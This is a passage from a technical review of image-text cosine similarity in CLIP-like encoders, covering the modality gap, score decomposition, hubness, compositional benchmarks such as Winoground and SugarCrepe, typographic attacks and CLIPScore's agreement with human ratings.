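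| Model and data | Source | Image-image, random | Text-text, random | Image-text, random | Image-text, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MS-COCO photographs and captions | Liang and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.15 (calculated) | |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | *Modest-Align* | | | | 0.30 (if temperature is 0.01) |
| CLIP, COCO-QA photographs and questions | Restrepo and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.73 | | |
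| SigLIP, COCO-QA | Restrepo and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.55 | | |
| CLIP, Fakeddit news posts | Restrepo and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.56 | | |
| SigLIP, Fakeddit | Restrepo and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.53 | | |
| CLIP, chest X-rays and reports | Restrepo and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.84 | | |
| SigLIP, chest X-rays and reports | Restrepo and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.74 | | |
| MedSigLIP, chest X-rays and reports | Restrepo and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.53 | | |

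In CLIP, the cosine similarity of a matched image-text pair is only about 0.15 higher than that of an unrelated pair. At a logit scale of 100, that difference makes the matched caption about three million times as probable as the unrelated one. A cosine of 0.30 between an image and a text is therefore a good match in CLIP, although two images with a cosine of 0.30 would be less alike than a random pair of images.

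The baseline depends on the data as much as on the model. CLIP and SigLIP give all chest X-rays similar embeddings, while MedSigLIP, a version trained on medical images, spreads them out far more. CLIP gives the questions in COCO-QA a higher average cosine than ordinary captions, probably because the questions resemble one another in form. Ayli, Jalloul and colleagues (2025) also found in *UISearch* that image-image cosines for 20,396 screenshots of financial software were bunched close to 1 in CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. It is therefore better to measure a baseline on the images and texts in question than to take it from a table.

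Differences in baseline can also dominate comparisons between models. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the cosines that different encoders assign to the same pairs of MS-COCO items. Cosines from DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder typically differed by about 0.55, even though both encoded the same photographs. Cosines from DINOv3 and a text encoder given the captions differed by only about 0.17. The larger difference between the two image encoders more likely reflects the much higher image-image baseline that Filus and Pokuciński found in CLIP than in DINOv3, rather than greater disagreement about the photographs.

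### Why images and texts stay apart

Liang and colleagues proposed that the gap begins with the random starting weights. When they initialised the same network 25 times, its embeddings of the same data formed a different cone each time, so CLIP's two encoders would start out apart. They then trained two small CLIP models on MS-COCO. In the first, which started normally, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, and the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting position therefore influences the final size of the gap, but training produced most of the gap in the second model.

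Both models trained throughout at a temperature of 0.01, which OpenAI's CLIP reached only later in training, and temperature matters. Liang and colleagues moved the finished CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other or further apart. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82, but at higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. This only tests rigid shifts of a trained model, so a differently trained model without a gap might do just as well. But fine-tuning at six temperatures between 0.01 and 1 gave a consistent result, with higher temperatures leaving smaller gaps.

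They reproduced the effect with six image-text pairs on a sphere. Two of the pairs were mismatched, with each image closer to the other's caption than to its own. At low temperature, the loss was then lower with a gap between images and texts, but this was no longer so when they removed the mismatch. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore seem to be part of the cause of the gap.

Fahim and colleagues trained two encoders on pairs of identical photographs, with no starting gap and no mismatched pairs, and the two sets of embeddings still became separable. They conclude that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap, but their measurements support only the narrower claim that the loss alone can make the two sets distinguishable. The distance between the two centres rose only from 0.00 to 0.06, compared with 0.66 on the same measure for a CLIP model that they fine-tuned normally, so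 this experiment doesn't account for the large displacement in CLIP. In a three-dimensional space, which has hardly any spare directions to keep the sets apart, training on 1,000 real captioned photographs made the image and text embeddings merge.

Mager and colleagues attribute the gap to which pairs the loss compares. CLIP's loss pushes images away from the wrong texts but never away from other images, so it doesn't penalise separate clusters of image and text embeddings. Their alternative, xNCE, swaps some of the image and text embeddings before computing the table of cosines, so some of the wrong pairings are between two images or two texts. If there is a gap, those pairings have high cosines and raise the loss. When they fine-tuned CLIP this way, the gap shrank, retrieval on MS-COCO stayed about as good as with the ordinary loss, and zero-shot classification improved on all four benchmarks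 they tried.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) show in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that a learned temperature and bias can drive SigLIP's yes-or-no loss to zero for many different arrangements of the embeddings. They use this to explain the image-text gap in both SigLIP and CLIP. Since these arrangements satisfy the loss equally well, the loss does not favor those without a gap.

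Another line of work attributes the gap to the data. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, so an image embedding could carry information that no text embedding can match. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) calls this information imbalance and identifies it as the trigger of the gap. *UOT-Gap* (2026) uses the idea to define a measure based on unbalanced optimal transport. Optimal transport finds the way to move one cloud of points onto another with the smallest total penalty, and the unbalanced version also allows points to be deleted or created for an added penalty. The penalty that remains represents what one modality contains and the other lacks. The paper proves that missing content makes some penalty unavoidable, but this result about the measure does not establish how training behaves.

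Gideoni and colleagues give examples of the imbalance. Two photographs of British city streets have a cosine of 0.96 in DINOv3, but their captions have a cosine of 0.44 in a text encoder, because one describes red buses and the other a building at night. Two photographs of small birds on branches have a cosine of −0.06, although their captions are nearly the same and have a cosine of 0.97. The image and caption cosines differ by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs in MS-COCO. With such data, image and caption embeddings can't form clouds of the same shape, but that alone doesn't mean the clouds have different centres.

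*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) argues that imbalance isn't enough. It shows that when two images share one caption, the loss pulls all three embeddings together. However, the example has only one caption, so the model doesn't have to distinguish the right text from any others, and the formula leaves out the temperature.

The explanations are more compatible than the papers sometimes suggest. If captions leave out a lot, even an ideal model can't always identify which caption belongs to an image, so it should spread its probabilities over several. At a low temperature, that requires small differences between cosines. A model can keep them small by giving every image embedding the same large component and every text embedding another one, which leaves less length for everything else. *Two Effects, One Trigger* similarly describes the gap as a symptom of changes that spread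 the probabilities out more. The differences would be just as small whether the image and text components pointed in the same direction or in opposite directions. Which of the two a model ends up with may then depend on its starting weights, as the experiment with rotated embeddings suggests.

### Splitting the score into four terms

To see what a baseline does to individual scores, write each embedding as its modality's average plus a remainder: $\hat v=\mu_v+\tilde v$ and $\hat t=\mu_t+\tilde t$. The remainders average to zero. Multiplying out gives

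$$\hat v\cdot\hat t=\underbrace{\mu_v\cdot\mu_t}_{\text{constant}}+\underbrace{\tilde v\cdot\mu_t}_{\text{image-only}}+\underbrace{\mu_v\cdot\tilde t}_{\text{text-only}}+\underbrace{\tilde v\cdot\tilde t}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

The constant is the baseline, about 0.15 in CLIP. Only the interaction term depends on both the image and the caption. Over a set of matched pairs, the image-only and text-only terms average to zero, so the matched average of about 0.30 is roughly 0.15 from the baseline plus 0.15 from the interaction.

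When several captions are scored against one image, the baseline and the image-only term are the same for all of them, but the text-only term can change which caption scores highest. The text-only term is the caption's average cosine over all images minus the baseline. In an invented example, the baseline is 0.15 and a picture of a heron has an image-only term of 0. The caption "a photograph" has a text-only term of 0.08 and no interaction with any image, so it scores 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23 on the heron picture. "A heron in a pond" has a text-only term of −0.02 and an interaction of 0.09 with the picture, so it scores 0.15 − 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.22. The generic caption scores higher, and it also scores 0.23 on every other picture with an image-only term of 0, whatever the picture shows.

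In theory, generic captions should have high text-only terms. For any caption $y$, the ratio $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$ averages exactly 1 over all images. Its logarithm, the PMI, therefore averages at most 0, and reaches that average only if the caption is equally likely with every image. A specific caption has a high PMI with a few images and a very negative PMI with the rest, so its average is low. An ideal model would still rank the heron caption above "a photograph" for the heron's own picture, because the heron caption's PMI with that picture is positive, while that of "a photograph" is about 0. The error in the example arises when a trained model's interaction is too weak to offset the difference between the text-only terms.

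Sharma and Saxena measured how much the text-only term matters in classification. They use a similar split, but only along the direction that accounts for most of the gap. Subtracting the images' average position along this direction only shifts each class caption's score by a fixed amount. Across five classification datasets and three encoders, the subtraction changed 27% of predictions. It turned 7.8% of all predictions from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. This suggests that the term contains some useful information as well as bias.

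### What each repair removes

The four terms can be used to compare corrections that papers often group together as ways of closing the gap. Each entry below describes the dot product before any rescaling to length 1.

| Repair | Constant | Image-only | Text-only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract the baseline from every score | removed | kept | kept | kept |
| subtract each caption's mean score over a dataset | removed | kept | removed | kept |
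| shift images and texts until their averages meet halfway | changed | changed | changed | kept |
| centre: subtract each modality's average embedding | removed | removed | removed | kept |
| centre and whiten | removed | removed | removed | reweighted |

Subtracting the baseline makes scores easier to read but can't change a ranking. By contrast, subtracting each caption's mean score over a set of images replaces $\hat v$ with $\hat v-\mu_v$, since $\hat v\cdot\hat t-\mu_v\cdot\hat t=\tilde v\cdot\hat t$. For a single image, this ranks captions exactly as the interaction alone would. The correction depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. If half the images show dogs, for example, captions about dogs will have higher mean scores, so more will be subtracted from them.

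Shifting both clouds so that they are centred on $m$, the midpoint between their averages, closes the gap but doesn't remove the baseline or the text-only term. The score becomes $\lVert m\rVert^2+\tilde v\cdot m+m\cdot\tilde t+\tilde v\cdot\tilde t$. With the figures from Liang and colleagues, the baseline $\lVert m\rVert^2$ is about 0.32, roughly double the 0.15 before the shift. The text-only term $m\cdot\tilde t$ now partly favours captions that resemble the average caption.

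Whitening centres the embeddings, then stretches or shrinks them along different directions so that they vary equally along all of them and no two directions are correlated. Liang and colleagues cite work in which similar post-processing improved language embeddings. For image-text scores, whitening is risky because it magnifies directions along which the embeddings hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise. Like the rescaling that Steck and colleagues criticised, it changes cosines relative to one another.

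Sharma and Saxena compared four operations on the same models. Three change the embeddings only along the main gap direction. The first subtracts the average position along it, the second deletes the direction, and the third deletes it and scales the embeddings back to length 1. The fourth operation fully centres the embeddings and then scales them. Sharma and Saxena tested each operation on classification, ordinary image-text retrieval, and mixed search, where images and texts are ranked together in one index for each query.

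| Operation | Classification accuracy (points) | Ordinary retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed search (NDCG@10, a ranking score up to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract average position | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| delete the direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| delete it and rescale | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| centre fully and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

All four help mixed search. Without a correction, irrelevant texts rank above relevant pictures, because an unrelated caption has an average cosine of 0.51 with a text query, while the right photograph has about 0.30. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports a large improvement from centring alone. Centring also beat VLM2Vec, an embedding model that needs 75 times as much computation.

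In ordinary retrieval all the candidates are of one kind, so this problem does not arise. Deleting the direction and rescaling reduced performance most there, because the deletion shortens some embeddings more than others, and rescaling boosts those it shortened most. When Sharma and Saxena partly undid the rescaling, mean recall rose from 0.707 to 0.844, close to the original 0.851.

Earlier results are mixed in the same way. Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings to narrow the gap and raised accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, from 54.1% to 56.5%. On CIFAR-10, a larger gap worked best, raising accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8%. They picked the best of a range of shifts for each dataset, and on two others the gain was about a tenth of a percentage point or less, which could easily be luck. Widening the gap to 0.97 also reduced the share of photographs of people for which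 CLIP's top label was offensive, from 15.7% to 13.7% for the group with the highest rate. Since shifting adds a different amount to each caption's score, it can lower the scores of offensive labels without CLIP having learned anything about faces.

Restrepo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on concatenated image and text embeddings. They found that partly closing the gap usually helped, while closing it completely sometimes did slightly worse. A linear classifier with an adjustable offset can cancel any constant shift, so the benefit must come from the rescaling after the shift or from easier training.

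The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to quality. Xu and Leiva (2025), in *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval*, found that it doesn't necessarily predict retrieval performance. *Two Effects, One Trigger* concludes that other factors usually affect performance more than the gap does, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that narrowing the gap after training has made results worse in earlier work. Closing it during training has worked better. According to a summary in *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), one study that did this found a clear benefit for retrieval, while classification depended more on how evenly the embeddings were spread. Fahim and colleagues added loss terms that reward spreading embeddings evenly and keeping matched pairs close. This cut the distance between the centres from 0.66 to 0.08 and improved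 zero-shot classification, but the improvement may come as much from the spreading as from the smaller gap.

### Hubness

In a space with many dimensions, some items appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others, and some appear among the neighbours of almost none. Researchers call this hubness and the popular items hubs. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) traces the subject to 2010 work by Radovanović and colleagues, who found hubs in many kinds of data. A caption with a high text-only term is an obvious candidate for a hub, because that term raises its similarity to every image.

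*NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often each item appeared in neighbour lists when CLIP was used for retrieval, and found 937 items that appeared fewer than four times. A training method designed to balance the lists reduced that number to 121 and improved retrieval. Training can also make hubs worse. In *SPECS* (2025), training a version of CLIP to reward detailed captions made some captions too similar to many images. The model was better at judging details but worse at ordinary retrieval and classification.

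Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, connect hubs directly to the gap. They shifted CLIP's embeddings by increasing amounts on ten classification datasets. As the gap shrank, accuracy rose and then fell. As accuracy fell, the model assigned more and more images to a few classes. The shift adds an amount to each class caption's score that depends on the caption's position along the gap, so they could predict which classes would gain images. With the gap fully closed, the rank correlation between this amount and the number of images assigned to the class averaged 0.74 across the datasets and was positive in all ten. Wrong answers were also concentrated in the classes that gained images. For methods that close the gap by further training, Sato and colleagues found a weaker link between concentrated predictions and lower accuracy, and they don't claim that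 one causes the other.

Many corrections for hubs adjust the similarity scores. Cross-domain Similarity Local Scaling, originally developed for matching words between languages, doubles the cosine between two items and subtracts each item's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other modality. This resembles subtracting a caption's mean score, but the mean covers only the images closest to the caption, so the method can lower the scores of a caption that is a hub for street scenes but not for pictures in general. *Prediction hubs* points out that researchers have rarely asked whether hubs are always a fault. The caption "A photograph" is true of every photograph, so a score that penalizes it measures how distinctive a caption is as well as whether it fits.

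## Controlled tests: changing the caption or the picture

A high cosine for the right caption doesn't show which parts of the caption mattered. If CLIP ranks "a dog chasing a cat" above "a plate of pasta" for a photograph of the chase, it may have used only the words "dog" and "cat". Researchers therefore change one detail of a caption or a picture and check whether the cosine moves in the right direction.

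### Swapped words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 pairs of photographs, each with two captions that use the same words in a different order, like "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model scores all four combinations of picture and caption. The human results come from crowd workers, who saw one picture and one caption at a time.

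| Score | Condition for passing | Chance | People | CLIP (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | each picture scores higher with its own caption | 25% | 89.5% | 30.8% |
| image | each caption scores higher with its own picture | 25% | 88.5% | 10.5% |
| group | both | 16.7% | 85.5% | 8.0% |

CLIP's image and group scores are below chance, and a little algebra shows how that can happen. The four cosines can always be written as

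$$s_{11}=m+a+b+c,\quad s_{22}=m-a-b+c,\quad s_{12}=m+a-b-c,\quad s_{21}=m-a+b-c,$$

where $s_{12}$ is the cosine of picture 1 with caption 2. Here $m$ is the average, $a$ is the advantage of picture 1 whatever the caption, $b$ is the advantage of caption 1 whatever the picture, and $c$ is the gain from correct pairing. The text score requires $c>|b|$, the image score requires $c>|a|$, and the group score requires both. If the scores are random, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equally likely to be the largest in size, and $c$ is positive half the time, which gives one in six.

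In an invented example, $m=0.28$, $a=0.03$, $b=0.01$ and $c=0.005$. Picture 1 scores 0.325 with its own caption and 0.295 with the other, while picture 2 scores 0.245 with its own and 0.255 with the other. The model fails all three tests even though correct pairing raises its scores. A group score below chance therefore doesn't prove that a model favours the wrong pairing. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that the group score understates what models can do, and proposes a score based on the best overall matching. With two pictures and two captions, the correct matching has the higher total whenever $c$ is positive, so chance is 50%.

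Some Winoground items are also hard for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of them needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or barely grammatical captions. But people pass most items, so these difficulties alone don't explain the newer encoders' low scores. Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 contrastive encoders in *CompoSET*, and the highest Winoground group score they reported was 15.2%, from a large SigLIP-2 model. Generative models do much better. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports a score of 66.0%.

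Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a larger test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with over 50,000 cases. In two of its tasks, the model chooses between a true caption and one with two parts swapped, so chance is 50%. CLIP scored 63% when the swap reversed a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and 62% when it switched the attributes of two objects. In the order tasks, the model chooses between a caption and four scrambled versions of it, so chance is 20%. CLIP picked the original 46% of the time on MS-COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs.

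Yuksekgonul and colleagues also scrambled the word order of every caption in ordinary retrieval tests and, separately, cut every picture into pieces and rearranged them. Most models lost only a little accuracy in either case. Ordinary retrieval hardly requires word order or layout, which supports the view that the contrastive loss does little to make a model learn them.

### Rejecting a caption without the picture

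A reader can reject a wrong caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from ARO and similar tests to two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks, choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption did better than the best of 17 CLIP models.

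Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe as a replacement. They used ChatGPT to turn captions from MS-COCO into wrong ones that were still sensible and fluent, and people removed any that were true of the picture. For each remaining example, they calculated how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the true caption was than the wrong one. They then discarded examples until every combination of the two differences was as common as the same combination with both signs reversed. The accuracy of both text-only models fell to about 50%, which is chance.

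The 7,512 remaining examples replace an object, attribute or relation, swap two objects or attributes, or add something that isn't there. But the balancing removed only the clues that those two models could detect. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model on text alone, fine-tuned it on MS-COCO captions, and had it choose the more likely caption.

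| Change in the wrong caption | People | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Best of 17 CLIP models | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object replaced | 100% | 90.9% | 96.9% | 71.1% |
| attribute replaced | 99% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 74.8% |
| relation replaced | 97% | 69.2% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| objects swapped | 99% | 61.4% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| attributes swapped | 100% | 64.0% | 74.9% | 78.8% |
| object added | 99% | 77.2% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
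| attribute added | 99% | 68.8% | 86.1% | 99.2% |

The text-only model beats every CLIP model in five of the seven categories. CLIP may still use the picture in those five, but its accuracy there can't prove it. The clearest evidence that the cosine depends on the picture comes from replaced objects, where CLIP is far ahead of the text-only model. Added details are easy to reject without a picture because they make a caption longer, and a longer caption is usually less probable.

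SugarCrepe++, a later version, adds a second true caption in different words, and both true captions must score higher than the wrong one. Random scores would meet this requirement a third of the time. In Delisle and Perona's comparison, the large SigLIP-2 model reached 84.3% on SugarCrepe and 75.8% on SugarCrepe++, while the original CLIP reached 78.6% and 65.5%. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 85.1% on SugarCrepe for FSC-CLIP, which was fine-tuned on MS-COCO, but only 73.0% for the original CLIP, so the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that models fine-tuned on MS-COCO have an advantage, because the test's pictures and captions also come from MS-COCO.

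### Negation and counting

Given a picture of a cat and the captions "no cat" and "no dog", a model that ignores the word "no" would choose "no cat". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found this pattern in CLIP. CLIP's accuracy on negated objects was about 100% minus its accuracy on the same objects without negation, and it answered the negated question correctly on exactly those pictures where it failed to recognise the object.

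*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem more widely, with 79,000 examples in 18 variations. Models had to find pictures that contain one thing but not another, or choose among captions, some of them negated. Many performed at chance. CLIP does somewhat better on the existence questions in VALSE, an older two-choice test. Udandarao and colleagues report a score of 66.9%, where chance is 50%. But a language model that isn't given the picture gets 62.0%. A multilingual CLIP model with further contrastive training averaged 68.3% across languages on a translated version, according to *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025).

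Captions rarely mention what is absent. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a count in which at most 0.7% of training captions contained a negation. To make up for this, Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of artificial negated captions. *Not Just What's There* says such training works well on data like the training set but poorly elsewhere, and *Bi-MCQ* (2026) considers negation unresolved even after such training. *Bi-MCQ* concludes that the problem comes from both scarce data and the way models compare images and texts. The poor transfer after fine-tuning fits that conclusion, but artificial captions that were too uniform would also explain it.

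Numbers are a similar case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* reports that models count small groups better than large ones, and that caption writers tend to count small groups but write "several" or "a group of" for larger ones. Even when a caption gives a number, a model in training can usually pick the right picture from the objects alone.

*SITUATE* (2026) describes Paiss and colleagues' 2023 results on CountBench, a set of pictures whose captions give numbers from two to ten. Guessing would score about 11%. CLIP scored 33%, and fine-tuning raised this to 50%. Accuracy reached 76% only after they strictly filtered the training pictures and balanced large and small numbers. Counting ability therefore seems to depend partly on training data. On VALSE's counting questions, CLIP scored between 57.5% and 62.5%. On the subset built to mislead models, a language model that wasn't given the picture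 scored 68.0%, about ten points above CLIP.

### Editing the picture

Most of these tests keep the picture and change the caption. Winoground has two pictures per item, but they usually differ in much more than the captions describe. In a small subset, both pictures come from the same photo series, with similar people, background and lighting. On this subset, CLIP's image and group scores fell to 0%, while people's group score was 91.3%.

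Delisle and Perona built CompoSET to isolate single changes. An image generator edited 80 synthetic but realistic scenes, for example by turning a red tin blue, to produce 1,776 pictures. The edits changed 8% of the pixels on average. One of the two researchers checked every edit and discarded 22.4% of them. CompoSET is scored like Winoground, so random guessing would get a group score of 16.7%. The original CLIP scored 4.4%, and the best of the 22 encoders, again the large SigLIP-2, scored 13.9%.

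When one object changed colour, group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%, but when two objects exchanged colours, 21 of the 22 encoders scored 5.8% or less. The cosine often reflects which colours are present but not which object has each one, as the additive account by Kang and colleagues predicts. A value of $c$ close to zero and a larger $a$ or $b$ would produce the same low scores, so Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment doesn't follow from them.

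The original and edited pictures had an average CLIP cosine of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for two unrelated scenes. At a cosine of 0.986, the embeddings still differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2-2\times0.986}$, or 0.17. In principle, an edit could change the cosine with a caption by as much as 0.17, which is more than the typical gap between a matched and an unrelated caption. So the similarity of the two embeddings doesn't by itself explain the failures. The direction of the difference also matters, and it mostly isn't the direction that separates the two captions.

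*Revisiting Compositionality* suggests that the encoders still contain some of the missing information. It left CLIP's networks unchanged and trained an extra component to align their detailed outputs. The score on BISCOR-CTRL, a controlled test, rose from 1.4 to 15.1.

These experiments don't vary object size, cropping or background alone, so the evidence on these factors is less direct. *Advancing Compositional Awareness* cites small and out-of-focus objects as one reason for failures on Winoground. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose objects that took up a good part of the picture and cropped each picture to the smallest box containing both objects, and CLIP still scored only 62% and 63%. Small objects and distracting backgrounds therefore can't explain all the errors. On CompoSET, describing more of the surrounding scene in the caption lowered most encoders' group scores by two or three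 points. The captions fit within CLIP's input limit, so the extra description seems to have diluted the detail that mattered.

### Printed words

Text in a picture can change the score far more than these edits do. OpenAI reported in 2021 that a "finance" neuron in CLIP responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and it also works with labels handwritten on paper.

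Later test sets put misleading words on ordinary objects. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes two sets of photographs with sticky notes, containing 171 and 110 images, and a third set made by adding text to 5,000 ImageNet pictures with an image editor. *SCAM* (2025) found that text added by computer lowers accuracy about as much as real writing does, so the artificial sets are a reasonable substitute. It also found SigLIP more robust than CLIP, with average accuracies under attack of 75.8% and 69.0% among models trained on the same data.

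*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of the image encoder. These heads move information between parts of the picture, and switching them off improved performance on attacked ImageNet pictures by up to 22.06% and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) likewise found components that mainly encode printed words, and showed that disabling them helps larger systems that use CLIP as their image encoder.

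A high score for a printed word may be a correct estimate of PMI, since pictures with "pizza" written on them probably have "pizza" in their captions unusually often. The score is wrong only if it is taken to show which objects are in the picture.

### Training on hard negatives

A hard negative is a wrong caption that closely resembles the right one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made such captions by swapping nouns, adjectives or phrases, and used them to fine-tune CLIP on MS-COCO. For a batch of $N$ pictures, the model compared each picture with $2N$ captions, the originals and their altered versions. They also added pictures similar to those already in the batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved from 63% to 81% on ARO's relations, from 62% to 71% on attributes, and from 46% to 86% on word order in MS-COCO. Performance on classification and ordinary retrieval did not drop much.

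Hsieh and colleagues found that much of this gain came from clues in the incorrect captions. They compared NegCLIP with a model fine-tuned on MS-COCO without hard negatives, using both SugarCrepe and captions altered by the older, rule-based methods.

| Test | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| older method, swaps | 71.6% | 68.8% | 94.4% |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 80.8% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
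| SugarCrepe, swaps | 63.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| SugarCrepe, additions | 75.1% | 85.6% | 87.3% |

Hard negatives account for all of the improvement on the older kind of swap, but on SugarCrepe most of it comes from ordinary fine-tuning, and hard negatives add between 0.6 and 4.5 points.

Training of this kind can also make a model too sensitive to wording. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that methods using specially made hard negatives lose much of their accuracy on SugarCrepe++, which requires a model to accept a paraphrase. In Delisle and Perona's results, a hard-negative model called CLoVe had the highest SugarCrepe score, 84.9%, but scored 56.1% on SugarCrepe++, nine points below the original CLIP. NegCLIP scored 67.4% on SugarCrepe++, so the loss depends on the training method.

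The gains carry over poorly to edited pictures. On BISCOR-CTRL, NegCLIP scored 1.8 and FSC-CLIP 1.2, against 1.4 for the original model. Delisle and Perona conclude that hard negative captions don't help on CompoSET either, because NegCLIP's 7.0% is below the 7.8% of a CLIP model that was trained on other data and divides pictures into smaller patches. NegCLIP did improve on the original CLIP of the same design, which scored 4.4%, but it remained well below chance.

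### Consequences for neuron labels

None of these experiments labelled neurons, so applying their results to labelling is an inference. The cosine works best for labels such as "dog" or "bridge". In all but the smallest training runs, CLIP models give the correct caption a higher cosine than one with an object replaced about 91% to 97% of the time, and single-word labels avoid errors over word order. Labels such as "person to the left of a car", "no people" or "four objects" depend on distinctions that the cosine often misses. If a neuron responds to one of these, a method that relies on image-text cosines may instead label it with an object that happens to appear in its top-activating images.

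Texture is probably a weak area too, although the closest evidence is about materials. When CompoSET edits changed an object's material, group scores ranged from 1.7% to 16.4%, all below chance and well below the scores for colour changes.

A network can contain neurons that respond to things the image-text cosine measures badly. OpenAI found neurons in CLIP that appear to count, even though CLIP's scores are poor at distinguishing numbers. Conversely, if many of a neuron's top-activating images contain the same printed word, CLIP may give that word a high score even when the neuron is in another network and responds to the shape of a sign or the colour of a package.

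## Comparison with human ratings, and scores that replace the cosine

Controlled tests check whether the cosine reacts to one particular change. Human ratings allow a broader check of whether pairs that people consider good matches also have high cosines. Researchers have collected such ratings mainly to evaluate captioning systems and, more recently, image generators.

### CLIPScore

Before CLIP, researchers usually graded a machine-written caption by comparing it with reference captions, which people had written for the same picture. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed doing without references and using the image-text cosine:

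$$\text{CLIPScore}(v,t)=2.5\,\max(\cos(v,t),0).$$

The CLIPScore paper puts the words "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. None of the cosines it observed were negative, and they generally lay between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores over most of the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a CLIPScore of 0.75. The factor only makes the numbers easier to read, and it suits ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP used in the paper. A score can exceed 1, so 0.75 isn't a probability or a grade of 75%.

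Kendall's τ measures how well the score agrees with human ratings. It is the share of item pairs in a dataset that the score and the ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, here multiplied by 100. Without ties, a τ of 51.2 would mean agreement on about 76% of pairs.

| Rating dataset | Human judgements | SPICE | Best earlier metric | CLIPScore | CLIPScore with references |
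|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 5,664 pairs, three ratings each from 1 to 4 | 44.9 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| Flickr8K-CF | 48,000 pairs, at least three yes-or-no answers each | 24.4 | 29.5 | 34.4 | 36.4 |
| Composite | 12,000 ratings | 40.3 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 |

SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in a caption with those in the references. CLIPScore did better on all three datasets without using any references. The score in the last column combines CLIPScore with the highest cosine between the caption's text embedding and that of any reference.

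These figures depend on how the ratings are handled. Hessel and colleagues treated each of the three expert ratings as a separate item. When they averaged the ratings instead, SPICE's τ rose from 44.9 to 52.9, a bigger change than CLIPScore's lead over SPICE. Values of τ from different papers are therefore comparable only if ratings and ties were handled the same way.

The agreement comes mostly from easy cases. In Pascal-50S, another dataset, people chose the better of two captions. CLIPScore matched the majority choice 99.3% of the time when both captions were written by people but one belonged to a different picture. When both were correct, it matched only 56.5% of the time, against 65.1% for CIDEr, an older metric that compares a caption's wording with reference captions. This gap arises partly because the raters saw a reference caption instead of the picture, which favours metrics that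 use references.

The test pictures might also have been in CLIP's training data, so Hessel and colleagues collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online and had two captioning systems describe each one. For 86% of the photographs, CLIPScore was higher for the caption that most of the three raters preferred. But the raters preferred the same system's caption for 81% of the photographs, so always choosing that system would have done nearly as well.

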